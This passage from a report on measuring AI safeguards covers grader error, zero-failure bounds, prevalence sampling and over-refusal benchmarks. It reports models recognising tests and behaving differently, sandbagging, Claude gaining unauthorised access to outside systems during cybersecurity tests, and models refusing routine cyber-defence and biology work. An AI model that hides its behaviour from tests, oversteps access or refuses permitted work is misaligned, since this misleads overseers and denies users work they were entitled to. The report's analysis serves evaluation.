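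Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though for accuracy on academic questions, not safety. The correction formula divides by 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, and a small J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models in that subject put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, with its uncertainty, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison.

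FAR.AI could do this only in part. The grader missed 24.7% of jailbreaks from Gemini and 23.0% of those from Grok, so its misses shouldn't distort the comparison between those two much. The other 200 replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of them had a human label of jailbreak after the review, so the grader's miss rate on the models with the best results is unknown.

### What zero failures can prove

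Those 200 replies are still informative because people had read them. If a share p of replies are failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

For the 200 replies, the limit is 1.5%. Even if the grader was bad at recognising jailbreaks from Claude and GPT, it can't have missed many in that sample, which supports FAR.AI's finding that those models resisted its attacks better. The grader also had no false positives in biology, but it was tested on only 20 harmless replies there, so by the same rule the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

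Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. A classifier that flags none of 1,000 harmless conversations in testing might still flag 0.3% of them in use. On the example service with 10 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 conversations wrongly flagged daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

These trials have to be independent. If a team writes 100 attack prompts and rewords each one ten times, it has 1,000 results, but the ten versions of a prompt may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, n is 100 and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. A grader that misses failures raises the limit further. If it misses 23.6% of them, the limit after finding no failures is about 3.9/n.

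The rule also covers only the kind of case that the team sampled. A thousand failed attacks by students set a limit on what similar students would achieve with similar methods, but they are weak evidence of what a professional could achieve in six months.

### Models that recognise tests

A test score could be a poor guide to deployment if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even with a perfect grader and a huge sample. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models sometimes do this, and that they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also considers whether a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A model might do so to get deployed or face less monitoring, or because it is reluctant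 to behave dishonestly.

Researchers can look for transcripts in which a model mentions that it is being tested, but this probably catches only a small share of the cases in which it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this more often (11%). For an audit on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company's researchers chose the main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested, but they warned that this precaution was far from enough.

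Suppose a model gives harmful help in 0.5% of the attacks it recognises as tests and 5% of those it treats as real. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 1.4%, while its rate against real attackers is 5%. Tests could also overstate the failure rate, since OpenAI found that some models heeded warnings more in production than in comparable tests. The problem mainly affects measurements of a model's own behaviour. A team can measure a separate classifier on stored conversations, which don't change when they are used as a test.

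Anthropic's main reply is to make tests more realistic. Kumari reports that the company now bases scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its ways of measuring test recognition are imperfect, so it also wants arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. Its February 2026 risk report includes several others, based on limits on what the models can do without visible reasoning, attempts to examine their internal workings, and exercises with "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave). An assessment that misses the flaws researchers planted in these models can't be relied on to find other flaws.

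Monitoring can also produce false negatives. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

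thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes Anthropic's claim that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments. His point is that recognition matters most for the models that a test most needs to catch. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a serious hidden flaw, a test exposes that flaw 90% of the time, and sound models always pass. A pass then cuts the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.1%. But if flawed models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, a pass cuts the chance only to about 0.8%. Both cases end with the same passing score, and in the second it is worth very little.

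### Releasing the version that passes

Developers test many versions of a model during training and keep working until one does well enough to release, so the released version is bound to have good scores. As with the best of 20 classifiers, those scores may reflect luck or tuning to the tests instead of a real improvement.

Suppose a test detects a dangerous tendency 90% of the time, so a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing each time it is tested. If the developers try ten times to fix the flaw and fail each time, and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 65%. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the model passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

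Anthropic researchers who assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025 answered this criticism by saying that they hadn't trained the model heavily to do well on their assessment. When they had used one test heavily to guide training, they gave more weight to others. They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier version, and they had tested earlier versions too. This argument is reasonable for models that hide their flaws badly, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding them.

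Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for its Mythos Preview model has a section on "Goodharting", named after Goodhart's law. thezvi thinks the August report dismisses such worries too easily, because developers who know what they will measure are likely to optimize for it even if they never train on the tests. A developer could answer part of this objection by using held-out tests and publishing how many versions it tested and the results of those that failed.

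### Results without a stated inference

Many reports give scores and then a conclusion, without explaining how the scores support it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported for it. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model below its "high" risk threshold, or what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in the same area, but gave no human score for comparison. Results like these may be compatible with safety, but readers have no way to check whether they are.

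A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Somebody trying to misuse a model can usually try more than once, so the higher score is more relevant to risk. A report that gives only the lower score can make a capable model look safe, even if all its numbers are correct.

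Anthropic's August 2026 report states its reasoning more explicitly. It breaks the argument about misaligned models into numbered claims and acknowledges that many of them depend on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. This allowed thezvi to say which claims he accepted. He objects that some rest on little more than the company's experience, and that Anthropic sometimes concedes a problem without changing its conclusion.

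The report's claims implied a very low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, but Anthropic rated the risk low rather than very low. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept that rating and attributed it to increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. thezvi wrote that he would have wanted a rating at least that high even if he had accepted every claim.

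## How much harmful use gets through in ordinary traffic?

Tests show how safeguards handle selected cases. To find out how much harm gets past them in ordinary use, a team has to estimate prevalence, the harmful share of all traffic. Developers already count blocks, bans and user reports, but they can't estimate prevalence from these counts.

### Why counts of bans and blocks mislead

Suppose a service has 100 harmful conversations a day and its classifier blocks 50 of them. If engineers improve the classifier so that it blocks 90, the number of blocks rises by 80%, even though abuse hasn't increased. If abuse doubles and the classifier stays the same, the number of blocks rises by 100%. Someone who sees only the number of blocks can't tell whether the classifier improved or abuse increased.

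The amount of hate speech Facebook found doubled in one quarter of 2020. On Instagram, the count rose from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million. A Facebook vice-president put the rise down largely to better automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount of Hate Speech Facebook Found on Its Platform Doubled*. The company also said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had caught 95% before anyone reported it. That figure covers only removed posts, and Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company is missing.

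User reports also miss some harmful use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The prevalence of violating content there correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for. Reports are probably even less useful for measuring chatbot misuse, since the person who asks for help with a fraud is usually the only one who sees the reply.

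Anthropic's ban figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The company reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and fewer in the following half-year (Anthropic, 2025). Its latest figure is almost eight times the previous one (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
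| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The jump in bans in 2026 could come from more abuse, more users, better detection or a stricter policy. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts or conversations alongside the bans, so readers can't calculate a ban rate. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans, which may mean a larger share of the new bans were mistakes or Anthropic became more willing to reverse them.

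Anthropic's reports to NCMEC also rose, from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 15,079 reports a year later. In between, the company added a classifier that detects new abuse images to its existing method, which compares uploads with known images. The classifier explains little of the rise, since it produced only 2,018 of the later reports, while matches with known images produced 12,614. The counts don't show whether users uploaded more of this material or Anthropic checked more uploads.

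### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to draw conversations at random, read them and count the harmful ones. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not a safeguard flagged it, so the sample can reveal harm that every safeguard missed.

Suppose nobody knows how many of the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example are harmful. Reviewers read a random 3,000 and find no harm. By the rule of three, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, which is 10,000 harmful conversations a day. If the true number were 100, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 97% of the time. After 150 hours of reading, at three minutes per conversation, the team can't distinguish a service with 100 harmful conversations a day from one with several thousand.

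Estimates become more precise only slowly as the sample grows. To estimate a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 to within about 20% either way, reviewers would have to find about 100 harmful conversations, which means reading about 10 million.

### Sampling by classifier score

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The team divides the day's conversations into groups, or strata, by classifier score and draws a random sample from each, taking a larger fraction of the high-scoring groups. To correct for this uneven sampling, it multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of the group. The score affects only the chance of selection, and a reviewer still decides whether a conversation is harmful.

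| Group by score | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Estimated total | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 80 | about 140 |
| Next highest | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 50 | about 240 |
| All the rest | 9,890,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | about 14,800 |

The estimates add up to 130 harmful conversations a day, but almost all the uncertainty is in the last group, where the classifier gave low scores. If the classifier blocked the 10,000 conversations with the highest scores, it would appear to stop 80 of the 130 harmful ones, a recall of 62%. But if the last group contained 14,800 harmful conversations, recall would be about 0.5%.

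If the team had instead read 5,000 conversations at random and found no harm, the upper limit for the whole service would have been 6,000 harmful conversations. The stratified sample contained nine harmful conversations, whereas a random sample would probably have contained none. The team therefore learns far more about the abuse that its classifier can recognise, but its reviewers read less of the traffic where unrecognised abuse would be.

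The estimate is also very sensitive to individual labels in the low-scoring group. One harmful conversation among the 2,000 would raise the estimated total from 130 to about 5,100. One harmless conversation mislabelled as harmful would have the same effect, and a model that mislabels 0.1% of harmless conversations would make about two such mistakes in a sample of this size. The team therefore has to correct for the labeller's errors and have an expert check every conversation in this group that is labelled harmful. At Pinterest, when an alert flags a change in prevalence, experts review the items that most influence the estimate before the company accepts the change as real.

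Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of the same idea. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that no post has a chance of zero. The estimate then undoes this weighting:

prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance of selection) / sum of (views / chance of selection)

A post is labeled 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it also narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when the researchers raised the risk score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the sample then contained very few low-scoring posts and each of them carried a very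 large weight.

Pooling samples from several days lowers the upper limit for the low-scoring group. If the team reads 2,000 of the group's conversations every day for 30 days and finds no harm, the limit falls from 14,800 a day to an average of about 500 a day over the month. A burst of abuse on a single day could still go unnoticed.

### What platforms publish

*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as platforms known to publish prevalence. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures confidential.

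YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported a rate of 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. Barnett (2021) describes the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned and paid for. YouTube sorts views into four groups by the video's classifier score, with a fifth group for videos that have no score, often because they are new. Trained reviewers judge thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily using the previous 90 days of results.

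For the first quarter of 2021, this gave a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Barnett's conclusion puts the rate at about 0.01%, which contradicts his table. The margin covers only random sampling error. Barnett didn't have the underlying data and didn't evaluate the reviewers' labels.

YouTube can be this precise because violations there are fairly common. In a made-up population that Barnett designed to resemble YouTube's, the lowest-risk group has a violation rate of 0.05%, and reviewers check about 2,100 of its views a day, so they would find about one violation a day, or 95 in a quarter. If reviewers read 4,000 random chatbot conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 was harmful, they would find about four harmful conversations in a quarter.

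The rate also depends on the rules. Google's *Transparency Report* leaves out spam and warns that the rate will rise if YouTube bans new types of content.

Meta also measures prevalence, the share of views that show violating content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period. Meta attributes the fall to its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement, and the rise to world events. Prevalence is a better measure of success than a count of removals because it can fall when enforcement improves, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change, so these figures alone can't confirm Meta's explanations.

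Reviewers label Meta's samples by hand, sometimes with a second person checking and a third settling disagreements. Meta's *Prevalence metric* says that some violations are so rare that the company often can't find enough examples to estimate their prevalence, so it gives only an upper limit. The measure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, the part of Meta's services most like a chatbot conversation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's next reports will reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, which could shift the figures even if users see the same content.

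Platforms count views because one post can reach millions of people. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, but that reader may use it to harm many others. A developer therefore has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users, and should report severe harms separately.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users and the share of messages that show signs of serious distress.

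| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The shares would then correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other rows. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

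OpenAI calls these initial estimates and says they may change materially as its methods and definitions develop. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. OpenAI acknowledges some false positives but doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for them. If its system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users for psychosis or mania, false positives would make up more than 40% of the 0.07% estimate.

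The figures measure distress among users, and ChatGPT may have responded well in most of these conversations. To estimate how often it failed people in distress, we would also need the share of those conversations in which it responded badly. OpenAI reports that undesired responses to self-harm and suicide fell by an estimated 65% in real use, but doesn't give the rate before or after the fall. The updated model complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of self-harm and suicide tests, but the company chose difficult conversations for these tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

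Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse as well as ban counts. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), it describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much the attackers gained from using AI. Such case studies can show that a kind of misuse happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because they include only misuse that Anthropic found and chose to describe.

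### Who may read the conversations

Pinterest samples posts that other people have viewed, whereas a chatbot developer samples private conversations, in which users may discuss an illness or their employer's secrets. Pinterest keeps its samples in tables with restricted access, deletes them after a set time, and uses the labels only for measurement, never to act against a user. A chatbot developer could adopt these rules, remove names and account details, and let only a small trained group read the text. It would also have to decide in advance what reviewers should do if they find a credible plan to hurt someone, since a strict measurement-only rule would forbid any response.

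Anthropic has a tool that uses a model to group conversations into broad topics, so staff can study how people use Claude without opening individual chats. The tool can cover far more traffic than human reviewers could and reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but it can't confirm that a particular conversation is harmful. A topic such as "writing affectionate messages" might include novelists, shy people and romance scammers. If the model misclassifies a scam as a love letter, the topic summary won't reveal the mistake.

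Anthropic relied on a model in this way after discovering that its biological-weapons classifiers hadn't covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months, and that the setting responsible had also switched off the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

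This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the model failed to flag. Estimating that would take a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, and even if 3,000 sampled exchanges contained no harm, there could still be up to about 133,000 harmful ones. A prevalence estimate also covers only the traffic a team samples. Anthropic's February risk report hadn't treated these platforms as a source of risk, so a sample of ordinary customer traffic would have missed them. Sampling also misses any customers whose conversations a developer has promised not to store.

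A reasonable compromise is for a model to label a large sample and for people to read a small random part of it, including conversations the model labeled harmless. Pinterest checks its labels this way. But human review is most informative in the low-scoring group, where nearly every user is innocent. To lower the upper limit for that group to 100 harmful conversations a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 private conversations without finding any harm.

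## What do safeguards cost legitimate users?

The classifier in the worked example wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If it blocks them all, some users will reword the question and carry on, while others will lose an afternoon's work or move to a competitor. A developer therefore needs to know how often the classifier blocks harmless conversations, which users it blocks, and how the blocks affect them.

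### Counting wrongful blocks

The method that takes the least work is a benign test set, a fixed list of requests that the model should answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on one that covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused 0.01% of the requests through the developer interface and 0.59% in the consumer app. But Anthropic ran this test without its production classifiers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the 5% and 0.01% figures aren't directly comparable, but the 0.01% clearly leaves out a large source of blocks.

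Other test sets use harmless prompts that look dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes prompts such as "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program, and uses another model to judge whether each reply is a refusal. These prompts show whether a model overreacts to alarming words, but not how many users it turns away, because the test's mix of prompts differs from real traffic.

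For real traffic, reviewers can estimate how many blocks were mistakes by reading a random sample of blocked requests. This takes far less reading than a search for missed harm, because the blocks are already in the logs. If 180 of 200 sampled requests are harmless and the service blocked 10,000 requests that day, about 9,000 of the blocks were mistakes. But reviewers often can't tell a security consultant from a criminal posing as one. The sample also misses refusals written by the model itself, because they don't appear in the classifier's logs.

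Users appeal only when they know that something blocked them and think it worth complaining. Anthropic lets them report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, according to a company statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. At launch, however, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made its help with developing frontier AI models less effective without any notice to the user, so those affected couldn't know to appeal. After criticism from open-source researchers and AI safety experts, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026). It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

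Even users who notice a block may leave without complaining. Once they leave, they trigger no more blocks, so a safeguard can seem to improve because it has driven away the people it used to block. A team could check for this by applying a new classifier to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half are still active a month later. Comparing blocked users with unblocked ones would be misleading, because heavy users are more likely to be blocked and may also be more likely to stay.

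In a silent trial run, a classifier scores live traffic before launch without acting on the scores, so the team can count and read the requests it would have blocked. Anthropic did something similar with stored traffic from two older models. It used a language model to pick out purely defensive cybersecurity sessions and measured how much of this work its newer safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. A trial like this can't show how people respond to a block, and older traffic leaves out work that users will attempt only with a more capable model.

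### Scoring both errors together

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes FORTRESS, a benchmark that measures both harmful replies and over-refusal. It has over 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a benign prompt on a similar topic. For example, if the adversarial prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime, the benign one might ask for a history of it.

For the risk score, three language models check each reply against four to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content. The score is the average percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes, so a score of 20 doesn't mean 20% of the attacks succeeded. The over-refusal score is the percentage of 500 benign prompts that the model refuses. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which also tests Korean models, calculates over-refusal the same way.

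| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

DeepSeek R1 hardly ever refused a benign prompt and had by far the highest risk score of the five models. But Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more benign prompts than Claude 4 Opus and also had a higher risk score, so more refusals don't always mean more safety. Scale AI ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 joint first because the margins of error on their risk scores overlap. Sonnet refused nearly three times as many benign prompts as o3, a difference that risk scores alone don't show. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leaderboard lists only risk scores for newer ones.

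*CyberDualEval* (2026) combines the two kinds of error into a measure it calls refusal quality:

refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

This is Youden's J, applied to safeguards instead of graders. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, also uses J, because a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. But J treats refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one as equally important errors. A model that refuses 1% of harmless requests and 50% of harmful ones scores 0.49, and so does a model that refuses 50% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones. A team should therefore publish both rates as well as J.

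### Requests from cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

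The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Students happened to write different requests in the two groups, so the tasks rather than the words may explain part of the gap, although the researchers describe the groups as semantically equivalent. The published rates also imply that only about 5% of requests contained these words. Those requests would account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals, so teaching models to ignore the words would leave most refusals in place.

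Claims of authorisation seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the claims but kept the tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence of cause than the vocabulary comparison. It makes sense for a model to give such a claim little weight, because anyone can type one, but these models seem to have treated it as a reason to refuse.

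The overall 12.2% figure comes from a crude grader that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help". The paper also counts polite deflections and vague advice as refusals, though Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls all 12.2% outright refusals. In a check of 200 replies, the grader marked 50% as refusals and human labellers marked 35%. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

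That conclusion doesn't follow, because replies the grader had marked as refusals made up a much larger share of the checked sample than of the full set. The reported agreement implies that people judged 35 of the 100 replies marked as refusals not to be refusals, and found 5 refusals among the 100 replies the grader had passed. If those proportions hold for all 2,390 replies, the two kinds of error almost cancel out and the true refusal rate is still about 12%. Because this estimate relies on only five missed refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

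All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. But the researchers' concern about automated work still applies. A person can reword a refused question, but a software agent that meets a refusal may stop halfway through securing a system and report that it has finished.

### Routine biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that analyse biological data. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that hid a hazard, usually in an attached file. It ran 16 combinations of models and harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), with three attempts at each task.

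Depending on the combination, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which makes J negative. Systems that refused more of one type also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests they were reacting to the wording of the request. Most refusals came from the developers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only 4%.

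The test's design explains part of this result. Routine tasks often contained alarming vocabulary, while the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid it, so a filter that reliably stops plain requests for a weapon could still do badly on this test. The researchers don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task. But they took those tasks from published work, so a system that refuses 74% of them would obstruct a lot of ordinary research.

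LatchBio, which co-developed the benchmark, reports in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that it ran six openly available classifiers on 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the hazardous ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazardous tasks (76%) but refused 55% of the legitimate work. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the hazardous tasks. Four of the six classifiers blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. Changing the threshold would not have helped with another classifier, Shieldstral, because it tended to give harmless tasks higher danger scores than hazardous ones (its AUROC was 0.41, and random guessing gives 0.5).

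### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
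| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, studying how malware works | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, which may unlock only material that was probably harmless.

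One such fix affected legitimate users in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same flaws. The new classifier may have helped restore access to the model, but if Anthropic's account is right, it did little to reduce the danger from attackers.

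The margin in biology was wider still. In an undated outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test is small and covers only one point in time, but its results fit Anthropic's own account. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

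Anthropic's August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic didn't give the block rate before or after the update, so readers can't tell how many blocks remain. The company still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

These deliberate blocks make the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic's September system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. If Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester's request, that isn't a false positive by this definition, because Anthropic meant to block such requests, but the tester still can't do the work. A company could lower its false positive rate by widening its list of prohibited topics, without letting any more users through. Reporting intended and unintended blocks of legitimate work separately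 would prevent this.

A block also does less harm if the user still gets a useful answer. Fable 5 normally sends flagged requests to a less capable Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one test of agents, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% once the safeguards' effects were included.

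### Who bears the blocks

Suppose a service blocks 1 in 2,000 harmless requests (0.05%) and each user sends 200 harmless requests a month. If every request has the same independent chance of being blocked, about 9.5% of users will be blocked at least once in a given month (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰).

Blocks concentrate on a few kinds of work. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports, including one from a user who wanted help editing a résumé for an application security job. With a million users, the service would make 100,000 wrongful blocks a month. The table compares spreading these blocks evenly across users with a case where 90% of them fall on the 1% who work in security or biology.

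| Group | Users | Blocks per user each month | Users with at least one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with blocks spread evenly | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Security and biology users, with blocks concentrated | 10,000 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| Everyone else, with blocks concentrated | 990,000 | about 0.01 | about 1% |

The average block rate is 0.05% in both cases. Concentrating the blocks on security and biology users reduces the number of people who are blocked at least once from about 95,000 to 20,000, but each of those users now has about 1 request in 22 blocked.

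In its system card for Fable 5, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the interventions, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. The real percentage is probably lower, since AI developers are likely to be heavy users, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

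A developer usually doesn't know its users' professions, but it can rank accounts by how often its safeguards block them and have reviewers check a sample of the most-blocked accounts. In the example, the most-blocked 1% of users get one or two wrongful blocks a month if blocks are spread evenly, and about nine if they are concentrated.

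## How well do safeguards resist determined attackers?

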